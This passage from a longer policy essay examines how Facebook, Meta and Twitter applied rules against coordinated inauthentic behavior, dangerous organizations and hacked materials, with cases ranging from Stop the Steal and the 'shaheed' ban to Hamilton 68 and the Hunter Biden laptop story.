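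Some of the posts were so bland that no content rule would have caught them. Facebook's samples included one about new air conditioners on a Manila rail line, one about some beautiful fountains and one praising a senator for passing 150 laws. But according to VERA Files' *FB links Duterte social media head to shady pages, groups* (2019), its fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged one of the removed pages, Duterte Warriors, as a top sharer of misleading reports from dubious websites. Facebook could have taken those reports down one at a time, but the network would have remained and kept its followers.

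The takedown removed the whole network at once, including its groups. About 1.8 million accounts had joined at least one of these groups, and many presumably belonged to real people, who lost the groups along with the organizers. Facebook said the network mixed fake and authentic accounts but did not say how many were fake, so outsiders could not judge how central the fake accounts had been.

The company later used the rule, in September 2020, to remove 31 pages and 77 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it linked to people affiliated with the Philippine military. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020) credits the newsroom Rappler, which had investigated the network and was also one of its targets. A government would struggle to present either removal as an attack on its opinions, since anyone could have posted the same things under their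 own name.

### The deleted protest

Facebook's first use of the term had gone worse. On July 31, 2018, it removed 32 pages and accounts. It admitted in Meta's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) that its investigation was at an early stage and that it did not know who was behind them. It went public early because one of the pages, Resisters, had created an event for a protest in Washington, less than two weeks away, against Unite the Right 2, a white nationalist rally. Facebook also deleted the event page, "No Unite the Right 2 – DC".

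The protest was real, and five genuine groups had signed on to co-host the event. One organizer, Mark Lance, said activists had been planning the protest since June, at first offline and through personal networks (WPSU, 2018). A coalition called Shut It Down DC told DCist (2018) that Resisters had created the event but that local organizers had added their own messages, graphics and videos. VICE interviewed a Washington activist named Orsinger, who had helped manage the deleted page and learned of its removal from an email.

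The evidence of a Russian connection was weak. An Internet Research Agency account had co-hosted the Resisters page for seven minutes. Facebook did not attribute the network to any group or country. EFF (2018), a digital rights organization that criticized the deletion, had to correct its own article on this point.

About 600 people had said they would attend the protest, and another 2,000 had expressed interest. Goggans, an organizer, said in Colorlines' *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page* that the coalition lost touch with people it had reached through the event. Facebook offered to help promote a replacement, which soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested, according to HuffPost. Several activists thought the company's email about the deletion was spam or a phishing attempt.

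This was a wrongful stop, even if Resisters was as fake as Facebook believed. Facebook could have removed Resisters and left the event to the other hosts, but it treated the event as belonging to whoever had created it. The mistake was less in how Facebook defined deception than in how much it removed after finding it. Meta's current rule addresses this by saying that when operators take over or work through a genuine community, the company "may" remove the operators and let uninvolved people stay, although it doesn't promise to. An AI company has to make a similar choice when one employee at an advertising agency uses a shared account to run fake personas.

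### A movement of real people

The fake-account condition also limited what Facebook could do about Stop the Steal, the movement that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, a Facebook task force wrote an internal report on the company's response to the movement. BuzzFeed News revealed the report that April in *Hindsight Is 20/20* and then published the full text. A company spokesperson said the task force had not meant to share the report with the whole staff.

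The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. Facebook disabled it because its comments contained a lot of hate and incitement to violence, but new groups quickly replaced it. Employees reviewed each group separately and removed those that crossed a threshold for violations. They mostly could not act on individual posts because these tended not to break any rule. The task force concluded that this focus on individual violations had made the company miss the harm in the wider network.

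The Stop the Steal groups involved plenty of coordination. Two thirds of the people who joined did so through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each brought in at least 500 others, and 88 of them helped run other Stop the Steal groups. But most of the movement's administrators used authentic accounts, and the task force wrote that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

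This was not strictly a miss in the sense used so far, because the movement was not mainly a deceptive operation, although 125 of the 137 heavy inviters had probably disguised where they lived. The rule against fake accounts worked roughly as designed when it left hundreds of thousands of sincere people alone. Calling the outcome a failure implies that Facebook needed a second rule, aimed at something other than deception.

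It's unclear what the second rule should have been. One option was to limit behavior whether or not anyone was lying. Facebook had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day, and it added a temporary hourly limit for some new groups, but the groups still grew substantially. The task force also acknowledged that a democratic or human rights movement might use the same techniques to grow quickly. This growth was alarming because of the rate of hate speech and incitement inside the groups, which employees measured by scanning the posts. So the report's method for separating a dangerous movement from a legitimate one relied on content.

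Timing was also a problem, as the task force recalled that in November 2020 it was very hard to tell a coordinated effort to discredit the election from free expression by frightened and confused people. Facebook acted faster against a follow-on movement, the Patriot Party, by restricting groups that users joined in large numbers after it had disabled their previous ones. The task force thought this was much of the reason the Patriot Party did not grow as large. That may be right, but the Patriot Party was also competing with an established movement for the same supporters.

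### Sophie Zhang and slow enforcement

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Facebook until the company fired her in September 2020, described a different problem. Her examples involved deception that Facebook eventually agreed broke its rules. She gave her account in a farewell memo, which leaked that month, and in interviews with The Guardian in April 2021.

In 2018 Zhang found that an administrator of the official page of Honduras's president, Juan Orlando Hernández, also controlled hundreds of other pages that posed as ordinary people and applauded his posts. Facebook removed the network in July 2019, nearly a year after she reported it, and some of the activity soon resumed. In 2019 she found thousands of similar pages connected to Azerbaijan's ruling party, which left harassing comments on the pages of opposition figures and independent media. Facebook took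 more than a year to remove them.

Both operations used a gap in Facebook's rules. A user could have only one personal account but any number of pages, which were meant for businesses and public figures. A page with a person's name and photograph looked much like a person when it commented. Because Facebook's enforcement focused on fake accounts, one real account with hundreds of fake pages could escape attention.

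Zhang said that Facebook acted quickly when manipulation affected rich countries or was likely to attract press coverage, and slowly or not at all elsewhere. Facebook rejected her description of its priorities and pointed to the more than 100 networks it had removed around the world. The eventual takedowns in Honduras and Azerbaijan support her claim that the abuse was real, but they do not show why the company took so long. The main evidence for that is her own account, although François and Douek cite reporting and outside analysis suggesting that geography and public relations influenced which campaigns platforms pursued.

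Tips can also skew enforcement. France sent Facebook evidence about Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were also running a covert network there. Facebook eventually exposed the French network too. But few governments have the staff to prepare such evidence, and Azerbaijan's ruling party had no reason to report its own pages.

### Douek's objection and Facebook's reply

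Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies content moderation, questioned whether the rule was as neutral as it sounded. "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree", she wrote in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). Enforcing the rule requires deciding how many accounts make a network, and whether a false name or a hidden financial tie makes an account fake. Facebook made these decisions itself and explained little about them.

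Douek's first example was a prank in June 2020, when TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music reserved tickets to a Trump rally in Tulsa without intending to go. They swapped advice on getting phone numbers so they could register with false details, and deleted their videos after a day or two to conceal the plan. Many people found this funny. Douek asked how they would have reacted if QAnon conspiracy theorists had done the same to Joe Biden, or if the pranksters had been Russian.

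Facebook replied that the prank would not have met its definition, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead users of Facebook itself. It also said the definition did not cover 14 large pages that presented themselves as independent but published the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative website, at the same time and with the same text. Its reason was that the accounts behind the pages were not fake. Months later, the company conceded that the pages had broken a separate rule on branded content.

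These replies partly answer Douek. Whether an account is fake is a more definite question than whether a campaign is authentic, and a company can apply the same test to both parties. But the test misses cases like the Daily Wire's, where fourteen pages that seemed independent could mislead readers about how many people found a story worth sharing, even if every administrator used a real name. Outsiders also usually can't check Facebook's decisions, because the company holds nearly all the evidence on whether an account is fake.

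Comparing platforms also supports her view. As of 2021, Google and Twitter had disclosed Spamouflage, a large network based in China, as an influence operation, but Facebook had not included it in its reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior and had not explained why. François and Douek pointed out that the label determines how much the public learns. A network labeled as coordinated inauthentic behavior got a description and sample posts, while one labeled as spam only added to a total. A company could therefore attract or avoid scrutiny by choosing the label.

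Facebook accepted part of the criticism. Its *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior. The company described it as the first in a series of reports about these gray areas, but had not published a second one a year later.

### The rule on coordinated social harm

In September 2021 the company announced a rule for cases like Stop the Steal. *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) defined "coordinated social harm" as mostly authentic users organizing to repeatedly break Facebook's other rules. Facebook could then disable the accounts at the core of the network or show their posts to fewer people, as well as act against individual posts.

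The company first used the rule against Querdenken, a German movement opposed to Covid restrictions. It removed nearly 150 accounts, pages and groups ten days before a federal election and blocked the network's websites. Gleicher said the members had repeatedly posted health misinformation, hate speech and incitement, and typically portrayed violence as the way to end the restrictions. Facebook did not ban all Querdenken content.

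One critic objected in Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) that the removal had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own standards. SpaceDaily reported that David Agranovich, who oversaw the company's work against such threats, said it had to distinguish harmful networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change". The announcement did not explain how Facebook would do that. According to François and Douek, the company had used the rule only once by October 2021 and had not added it to its published standards.

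The rule combines behavior and content. Facebook acts only when a series of posts breaks its content rules, and coordination then determines how much it removes. The rule would probably have helped against the Stop the Steal groups with the most incitement, but it would have done much less about the rest of the movement, where most posts broke no rule on their own.

### Meta's rule and reports in 2025 and 2026

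Meta has since rewritten the rule. As of late November 2026, it covers "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. An earlier version required inauthentic accounts and an effort aimed mainly at manipulating public debate. "False identities" is broader and better fits pages that pose as people, as in Honduras. However, sophistication is also a matter of degree.

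The company also shortened its general rule on inauthentic behavior, which covers simpler cases. The older text prohibited misleading people about the popularity of content and about who owned or controlled a page. The current text mentions only misleading people about the identity or origin of a speaker or audience, and attempts to evade enforcement or abuse the reporting system. Other Meta rules, such as those on spam, may cover some of what the company removed. But this rule would now be harder to apply to a set of pages that hid their common owner, as the critics Douek discusses alleged the Daily Wire pages did.

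Meta says it enforces these standards without regard to content or ideology. But the same page bars a government that has imposed a lasting block on social media from using its official accounts to deny using force in an attack on another state's territory. This exception depends on who is speaking and what they say, and it does not require a fake identity.

Meta has traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China since public reporting began, according to its latest figures in the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 27, 2026). Every network described in the report used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to videos of invented people. Meta says it found them through behavior, technical traces and links between accounts, and that these methods still work against operations that use AI. Like the AI companies' case reports, this evidence covers only the operations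 that the company caught.

A content rule would miss one of these cases. A Russian network run partly by ANO Dialog, an organization linked to the Russian state, promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, while running surveys to measure whether Americans viewed him positively. The network deceived people about who was distributing the articles and why. Meta also removed a network that it traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. That network supported Ukraine's military and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. Its removal is some evidence that Meta does not apply the rule only to causes that are unpopular in the West.

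In practice, Meta also uses actor rules. Once it has tied a network to an organization, it removes new accounts connected to the old ones. It did so with the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind the long-running Doppelganger campaign. This saves investigators from proving the same deception repeatedly, but it has not driven the operators away. Doppelganger went quiet for more than a month in early 2026 and returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary's election.

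Meta reports on this work less often than it used to. Facebook began monthly reports in 2020, but by early 2025 they were quarterly. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covered only covert networks, from China, Iran and Romania. In 2026 the company published two reports, in March and August, in which covert networks are one subject among several. The August report also covers scams and terrorist groups.

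The reports still contain little about mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten content removals was an error. The August 2026 chapter on covert networks gives no such rate and mentions no wrongful removals. In 2018 Facebook announced that it had deleted the protest page, but it said the genuine co-hosts had "unwittingly" built interest in the event. The organizers had to tell reporters that the protest was theirs.

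## Lists of forbidden speakers: Meta's dangerous organizations and Hamilton 68

Meta's rule on dangerous organizations and individuals bars listed people and groups from Facebook and Instagram and limits what other users may say about them. By contrast, when Meta removes a network for coordinated inauthentic behavior, other users may still repeat what the network said.

The rule dates from 2012, when Facebook was under pressure over terrorist recruiting and banned organizations with a record of terrorism or violent crime. Facebook kept the list secret, arguing that publishing it would endanger employees and help banned groups evade the rule. In October 2021 The Intercept published a lightly edited copy, along with some of the instructions for moderators. The list had more than 4,000 entries, according to the site's article *Revealed*.

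### Who was on the list

Facebook calls listing somebody a "designation". Its staff made some designations by applying the company's own definitions of terrorism, hate and crime, but took many others from the US government. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries cited a Treasury Department sanctions list as their source, and many included passport and phone numbers from that list.

Meta barred anyone on its dangerous organizations list from having an account, and barred all users from claiming to be members of a listed group. From June 2021, a three-tier system determined what other users could say about those on the list.

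| Tier | Typical entries in 2021 | What other users could say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alleged terrorists, hate groups, drug cartels and street gangs | Nothing positive, even about nonviolent activities |
| 2 | Armed rebels who mainly attack governments | Praise for nonviolent acts, but no "substantive support" |
| 3 | Groups that Facebook thought might turn violent, including many American militias | Whatever they liked |

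Alleged terrorists made up 70% of Tier 1, and most of them were Middle Eastern or South Asian. The militias in Tier 3 were almost entirely white. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, thought the list created two systems, with the heaviest penalties falling on Muslim regions and communities.

Facebook replied that it sorted groups by their behavior. It had put more than 250 white supremacist groups in its strictest tiers, while the United Nations, the European Union and five national governments had together designated only 13. This is a reasonable defense of the names Facebook added itself, but it doesn't do much to justify those it copied from US sanctions lists, because the United States uses sanctions to punish foreign adversaries whether or not they are likely to hurt anyone. Facebook put the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company in the same tier as the Somali militant group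 al-Shabab.

Some of Facebook's own designations were also doubtful. It listed two anti-capitalist publications, Crimethinc and It's Going Down, as "armed militias". Both said they were media outlets and had no weapons, and Facebook did not explain the label when The Intercept asked.

Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that American law did not force Facebook to restrict discussion of everyone on the list, and that the company should admit the choice was its own. A company that uses a government's list also adopts the mistakes and foreign policy reflected in it. Just Security asked whether Facebook would also follow Israel, which had recently designated six human rights groups as terrorist organizations.

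### From banning groups to banning praise

A ban on a terrorist group's account is a simple actor rule. It became a rule about everyone's speech in a few steps, each taken for a sensible reason.

A banned group can ask sympathizers to post on its behalf, so Facebook prohibited "support", which includes passing on the group's statements. Admiring posts might help the group recruit, so Facebook also prohibited praise. These bans applied no matter who was speaking. Moderators were therefore enforcing a content rule, looking for a listed name and a positive tone, though the list of names came from judgments about actors.

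Tone is hard to judge, especially for a contractor reading a post from another country, so Facebook told users to make their intent clear and removed posts when it was ambiguous. Under the 2021 instructions, a user could say that a listed person was not a threat but could not say they "stand behind" that person, even if they thought the person did not belong on the list.

Instagram removed the journalist Rania Khalek's photo of a billboard at Baghdad's airport because it showed two commanders whom the United States had killed there. She said she had only wanted to show her surroundings. A moderator told The Intercept that posting a still from *Jojo Rabbit*, a comedy in which the director plays Hitler, could get a user banned. Facebook had also listed the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group in Ethiopia. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo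 users in Ethiopia* (2021) reported that some Oromo users who did not belong to the group said they could not mention its name.

People who live near a listed group probably need to discuss it most. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, for example, a rule about a militant group began to apply to discussion of the country's government.

### The lost exception

Facebook had made an exception for some of this discussion but later lost track of it. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". Öcalan has been in a Turkish prison since 1999, and both he and the PKK, which has used violence in pursuit of a Kurdish state, were on Facebook's list. The user wanted people to talk about ending Öcalan's solitary confinement and suggested protests,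 legal action, reading groups and memes. Two moderators, one after the other, decided that the post supported a dangerous person.

The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions. While preparing its case, Facebook found guidance from 2017 that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which listed individuals were held. Facebook had written the guidance partly out of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment but failed to transfer it to a new review system in 2018, and moderators generally worked without it for three years.

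Facebook restored the post in April 2021. In *Öcalan's isolation*, the Oversight Board asked how many other posts moderators had removed because of the missing guidance, and Facebook answered that it was "not technically feasible" to find out. The company also didn't track error rates for the individual rules within the policy. The number of wrongful removals is therefore unknown and might be large.

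The mistake lasted longer because Facebook had never published the exception, so users whose posts it removed could not point out that the company was breaking its own rule. The Board also thought the post should have stayed up even without the exception, since the user had endorsed neither violence nor the PKK.

### One Arabic word

Facebook extended the same logic to the word "shaheed". It usually translates as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident, a victim of an attack or a soldier killed in a war. Moderators had to treat the word as praise whenever it referred to a listed person. The usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply.

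In a request for the Board's advice, Meta (2023) estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It based the estimate on the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers rather than a statistical analysis. Meta had firmer evidence for the two months from November 2021 to January 2022, when removals for the word were the largest category under its dangerous organizations policy. It did not publish the percentage.

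The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, issued in March 2024, gave examples of posts that Meta would remove under its rule. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road whose name includes "shaheed" and the name of a listed person. In another, a human rights defender describes a government's summary execution of a listed man and calls him "shaheed". Each removal also brought a severe strike, so a news outlet that followed local custom by using the word in reports of deaths could lose its page.

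The Board commissioned research on more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, but the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta had presumably removed some of the worst. Nearly all the posts were about Palestinian casualties and did not mention a listed person or group, so the rule should not have affected them. The research shows that the word is usually innocent, but we can learn little from it about how people use the word for members of Hamas.

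Meta admitted that it had no concrete data connecting this kind of speech to violence. The Board accepted that a desire for martyrdom had been linked to violent acts in individual cases, and that some people use "shaheed" to glorify killers. It concluded that Meta could remove such posts without presuming that everyone else who uses the word is glorifying killers.

Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020 and consulted 44 outside experts and organizations, but it could not settle on a replacement and left the ban in place. A blanket ban was the easiest option to enforce because reviewers did not have to work out what anyone meant.

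### The review of Arabic and Hebrew enforcement

Users had complained for years that Facebook moderated Arabic more strictly, and fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 greatly intensified the complaints. That month Facebook deleted posts by Palestinians documenting Israeli police violence at Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Its staff had apparently confused the mosque with a listed organization that had "Al-Aqsa" in its name. The Oversight Board then asked for an independent study of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias.

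Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, and analyzed enforcement by human reviewers and automated systems. It found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content compared with Hebrew content, and described the bias as unintentional. Access Now, a digital rights group that had campaigned for a review, said the findings confirmed what civil society organizations had been reporting.

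BSR, quoted in the legal publication Lawfare, attributed the effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users to both Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations and error. The first cause comes directly from the list. Hamas governed Gaza, so a Palestinian discussing local politics was much more likely than an Israeli to mention a listed group. The errors are weaker evidence against actor rules because some had technical causes. For example, Meta had an automated classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

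Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and said it would study another six. It rejected only the proposal to fund public research on how far counterterrorism law should shape a platform's rules, which was the recommendation most likely to show how much of the list the law required. Meta said it would rely on its own lawyers instead.

### What Meta changed

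Meta has narrowed the rule several times. It published definitions of praise and support in June 2021. In August 2023 it allowed more political discussion, and The Intercept (2023) reported that the company had admitted internally to removing more speech than it intended. That December it replaced the ban on praise with a ban on "glorification", which means justifying a listed party's violence or hatred, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to join in.

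In July 2024 Meta agreed to end the blanket ban on "shaheed". Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* accepts the Board's proposal to remove a post for using the word only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Even then, exceptions such as news reporting can apply.

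Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's data team later found a 19.5% increase in daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. One would expect an increase if Meta had been removing legitimate posts, although news events could account for some of it.

As of late November 2026, Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* describes two tiers instead of three. It explicitly allows discussion of listed people's human rights, so the policy as written would now permit the Öcalan post. It no longer includes a category for conspiracy networks linked to violence.

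Meta has kept its central presumption that a post should be removed if the user's intention is unclear. For Tier 1, it may also remove "positive references" that do not glorify violence, which takes back much of what users gained when Meta stopped banning praise. A post also breaks the rule if it quotes a listed group directly without condemnation, neutral discussion or news reporting. In a decision about Syria, the Oversight Board (2025) warned that civilians in a fast-moving conflict use social media to share information that can keep people safe. It asked Meta to reduce the imbalance its rules can create in what the public hears from each side.

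Getting off the list is also still hard. Meta now has criteria for removing names, but a group that remains on one of three US government lists cannot qualify, however much it has changed. Meta declined to publish even the number of entries in each tier, because it thought people might misinterpret the figures.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a new case on December 2. Meta had disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement of the early 20th century. The account's name contained a racial slur, and the account had posted nothing else. If the picture had been an ordinary post, Meta would only have removed it. But Meta reasoned that a profile picture expresses an account's purpose, so it used the content of one image to classify the owner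 as a representative of the Iron Guard. The owner did not appeal, but Meta referred the case to the Board because it finds such judgments difficult.

### Hamilton 68

Meta chose the targets on its list deliberately. Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that tracked Russian influence on Twitter, used a list of accounts that nobody had checked individually. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank in Washington, launched the dashboard in August 2017.

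The dashboard followed more than 600 accounts. Its makers began with networks of accounts that engaged with material from Russian state media and known influence operations, then used an algorithm to select the most influential accounts in those networks. The dashboard displayed the hashtags, phrases and websites these accounts shared most, but its makers kept the account names private. They described the accounts as linked to Russian influence activities "wittingly or unwittingly".

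Journalists often left out the second possibility. They cited the dashboard in many stories about Russian bots promoting hashtags, and pundits used these stories to dismiss hashtags popular among conservatives.

Twitter could check the dashboard because it had the account data. It identified the accounts the dashboard was following, which numbered 644 according to the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank. Twitter's staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The Washington Times (2023) quotes an email in which Yoel Roth, then a senior official on Twitter's safety team, complained that the dashboard was wrongly treating "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots.

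Roth wanted to tell the Alliance that if it did not publish the list, Twitter would. Some colleagues worried about confronting a group with political connections, and Twitter did not make its finding public. The public learned of it in January 2023 from The Twitter Files, a series of reports based on the company's internal documents. By then the dashboard had been closed for four years. The people on the list had been unable to object because they did not know they were on it.

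The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never called every account Russian. It had said at the time that some were bots, some were trolls and some were real users, many of them outside Russia. It had also corrected reporters, for example when they used its data to claim that a campaign supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham had Russian origins. It said it kept the names private to protect people from harassment and had never shared them in a way that could get anyone removed.

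Much of this is fair. Matt Taibbi, the journalist who published Twitter's emails, suggested in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that the dashboard was one of the great media frauds, but the Alliance had published its method, which people running a fraud don't usually do. The dashboard also picked up some real activity. In January 2018 it showed that the accounts it tracked were interested in #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about the FBI. Data that Twitter released a year later contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts Twitter had tied to foreign operations. Yet the Alliance had estimated that such accounts were a "very, very small percentage" of those using the hashtag, and a news story about Russian support could easily give the opposite impression.

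The dashboard's category was weak because it put people "unwittingly" linked to a covert campaign under the same heading as the operators of a troll farm. In François's scheme, a manipulative actor *knowingly* takes part in such a campaign. Someone unwittingly linked to one may just agree with it, or may have shared an article from the Russian broadcaster RT without thinking about the source. A disclaimer on the methodology page was unlikely to correct that once headlines reported the findings.

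The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018 and replaced it with one that tracks only official and state-backed accounts from Russia, China and Iran. This largely solves the problem of attribution, and the Alliance can be open about which accounts it follows. But the new dashboard can't detect a covert network until someone else has exposed it.

### Attribution and the reach of a label

An actor rule must correctly attribute each person it affects, and it must not extend the label to people who merely talk about the actor or agree with it. Hamilton 68 got attributions wrong, and its use of "unwittingly" allowed the list to include such people. Meta had good grounds for listing the PKK, but its rule still silenced someone who had supported neither the group nor its violence.

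Meta applies a narrower actor rule to covert influence operations. It removes new accounts connected to the Social Design Agency, the Russian firm behind Doppelganger, but the rule does not stop other users from discussing or even admiring the firm.

A narrow rule is easier to evade, because a banned group can pass its messages to supporters. Meta's rules on fundraising and recruitment suggest a partial solution. They prohibit specific acts on behalf of a listed group, whoever performs them, and they would not affect a complaint about a road. They would also miss propaganda without an appeal for money or recruits, which some people will find unacceptable when the group is ISIS.

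An AI company that refuses to serve certain countries or owners faces the same choice. It could close an account run by the PKK and still help a student summarize Öcalan's ideas or a reporter translate one of the group's statements. Its classifiers would have to distinguish these users from the group, which is harder if past moderation has trained them to flag the name. The Oversight Board raised this problem in the Öcalan case when it asked Facebook to check whether its automated systems had been trained on posts that moderators removed while the 2017 guidance was missing. If they had, restoring the guidance alone would not have stopped the mistakes.

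## Blocked stories: the Hunter Biden laptop, the Vance dossier and the origin of Covid

A platform that suspects a hostile actor may restrict what everyone else can post, even if it has not identified the actor. Twitter and Facebook did this in October 2020, when they restricted a newspaper story about Joe Biden's son three weeks before the presidential election.

### The laptop story

Twitter introduced a rule against distributing hacked materials in 2018. Its chief executive told the Senate in *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (2020) that US officials had warned that foreign governments might use such documents to sway voters. By 2020 the rule barred everyone from posting hacked documents or linking to them on other websites. Users could still discuss a hack and share news reports that described the documents without reproducing them.

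The rule could already block material of public interest. In June 2020 Twitter permanently banned DDoSecrets, a group that had published a trove of hacked police files, and removed other people's tweets that linked to its site. Techdirt (2020) raised the question of whether journalists should have different rules.

In meetings throughout 2020, federal law enforcement agencies warned Twitter to expect "hack-and-leak operations" by foreign states before the election. Yoel Roth, who led the team that enforced the rule, said in a sworn statement that he also heard rumors there that such an operation would involve Hunter Biden. The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) quotes his statement.

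On October 14 the New York Post published emails about Hunter Biden's business in Ukraine. It said they came from a laptop left at a Delaware repair shop and never collected. The shop's owner could not positively identify the customer, and the Post had gotten the files from Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's personal lawyer. This looked a lot like the leak officials had predicted. Roth's team made a preliminary judgment that the material could have been hacked, according to Kelner (2020), a lawyer who represented Twitter before the Commission.

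Twitter blocked links to the articles in public tweets and private messages. It also locked the accounts of people who had already tweeted the links until they deleted those tweets. The Day's *Twitter CEO says it was wrong to block links to Biden story* (2020) reported that the company took hours to explain why. Facebook instead showed the story to fewer people while it waited for fact-checkers.

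Twitter soon gave way, announcing on October 15 that it would remove hacked content only if the hackers, or people acting with them, shared it directly. In other cases it might add a label. Dorsey said the next day that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong", according to Fortune (2020). A spokesman said the story would stay blocked because it showed personal details such as email addresses, which broke a separate rule. But by the end of that Friday Twitter had dropped this objection too, since the details were already all over the internet. The Post's own account stayed locked for about two weeks because Twitter did not apply new rules to old decisions, a practice it then changed for this case. Gizmodo's *No, Twitter Did Not Stop Blocking URLs and ‘Hacked Content’* reported that the company was still enforcing its old ban selectively.

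The suspicion was wrong. The FBI had taken the laptop from the repair shop in 2019, and federal prosecutors used data from it at Hunter Biden's 2024 trial on gun charges. A report drafted by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accuses the FBI of not telling the platforms that it had seized and authenticated the laptop months earlier. The report is partisan, but if it is right, the platforms were guessing about something the FBI already knew when it warned them.

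Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the committee in a letter that the FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian operation concerning the Biden family (Meta, 2024). He acknowledged that the Post's reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story". Fortune (2024) reported that Meta has since stopped demoting stories that fact-checkers have yet to review.

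Twitter never established who had supplied the files, or even that anyone had hacked them. It could not act against a hypothetical foreign agent, so it blocked the articles, which stopped the newspaper and its readers from sharing them. The revised rule is closer to an actor rule because it applies only to the hackers and their associates. Under that rule, the Post could have shared its story on Twitter even if Russia had stolen the emails.

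Republicans complained to the Federal Election Commission that Twitter's block of the laptop story was an illegal contribution to Biden's campaign. The Commission found no reason to believe that it was, because Twitter had credibly explained that its motive was commercial. But a company can still block genuine documents when it applies its own rule in good faith.

### The Vance dossier

Four years later the platforms had much better evidence about the source. On August 10, 2024, the Trump campaign said that hackers had stolen internal documents and suggested that Iran was involved (Barrow, 2024, *Donald Trump’s campaign says its emails were hacked and points to Iran*). Politico had received files on JD Vance and Marco Rubio from an anonymous email address. Two days before the campaign's announcement, Microsoft had reported that Iranian hackers had sent a deceptive email to a senior official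 on a presidential campaign (GZERO Media, *Trump campaign*). US intelligence agencies attributed the hack to Iran later that month, and in September prosecutors charged three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran denied any involvement.

News organizations that had the documents mostly reported on the hack and not on the contents. On September 26 Ken Klippenstein, an independent journalist, published the file on Vance, a 271-page study the campaign had compiled when considering him for vice president. Twitter, by then renamed X and owned by Elon Musk, suspended Klippenstein shortly after he posted a link.

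Accounts differ on why X suspended Klippenstein. Axios' *X suspends journalist who shared leaked Vance docs* (2024) attributed the suspension to the hacked-materials rule. X said, as quoted by ScheerPost (2024), that it suspended him for posting private information, namely Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. Klippenstein replied that he had only linked to the document and that anyone could buy the information in it.

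Meta blocked links to the dossier too, but cited its policies on hacked material and foreign meddling, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. Klippenstein wrote in *The Empire Strikes Back* that Google Drive also restricted sharing of the file. He wrote that no one was calling the dossier "fake or altered". The Washington Examiner noted that the Trump campaign did not outright confirm that it was genuine, but the campaign's main complaint was that Klippenstein was helping Iran.

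Meta imposed this block only a month after Zuckerberg's letter. The block was stricter than Facebook's limits on the laptop story, which users could still share. Meta seems to have concluded from 2020 that it should be surer of a document's source before restricting it, but it still treated the source as a reason for restriction.

### True documents from a hostile source

There is a reasonable argument for Meta's position. Hackers choose whom to target and which files to release, so a leak can mislead even if every page is true. Voters saw the Trump campaign's private research on its own candidate and nothing comparable from the Harris campaign. Letting stolen files spread freely also gives foreign governments more reason to steal more. And a platform has to decide quickly, because a correction after the election can't undo the effect on the vote.

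Klippenstein argued that voters should be able to read the document and decide for themselves. Common Dreams, which defended him, quotes his view that the press would have reacted differently if an independent group of hackers had taken the file. He published it under his own name, and its connection to Iran had been in the news for weeks, so his readers could allow for Iran's motives, much as Corliss Lamont could allow for China's when he read the *Peking Review*. Blocking links to the document also stops people from sharing it in order to criticize it.

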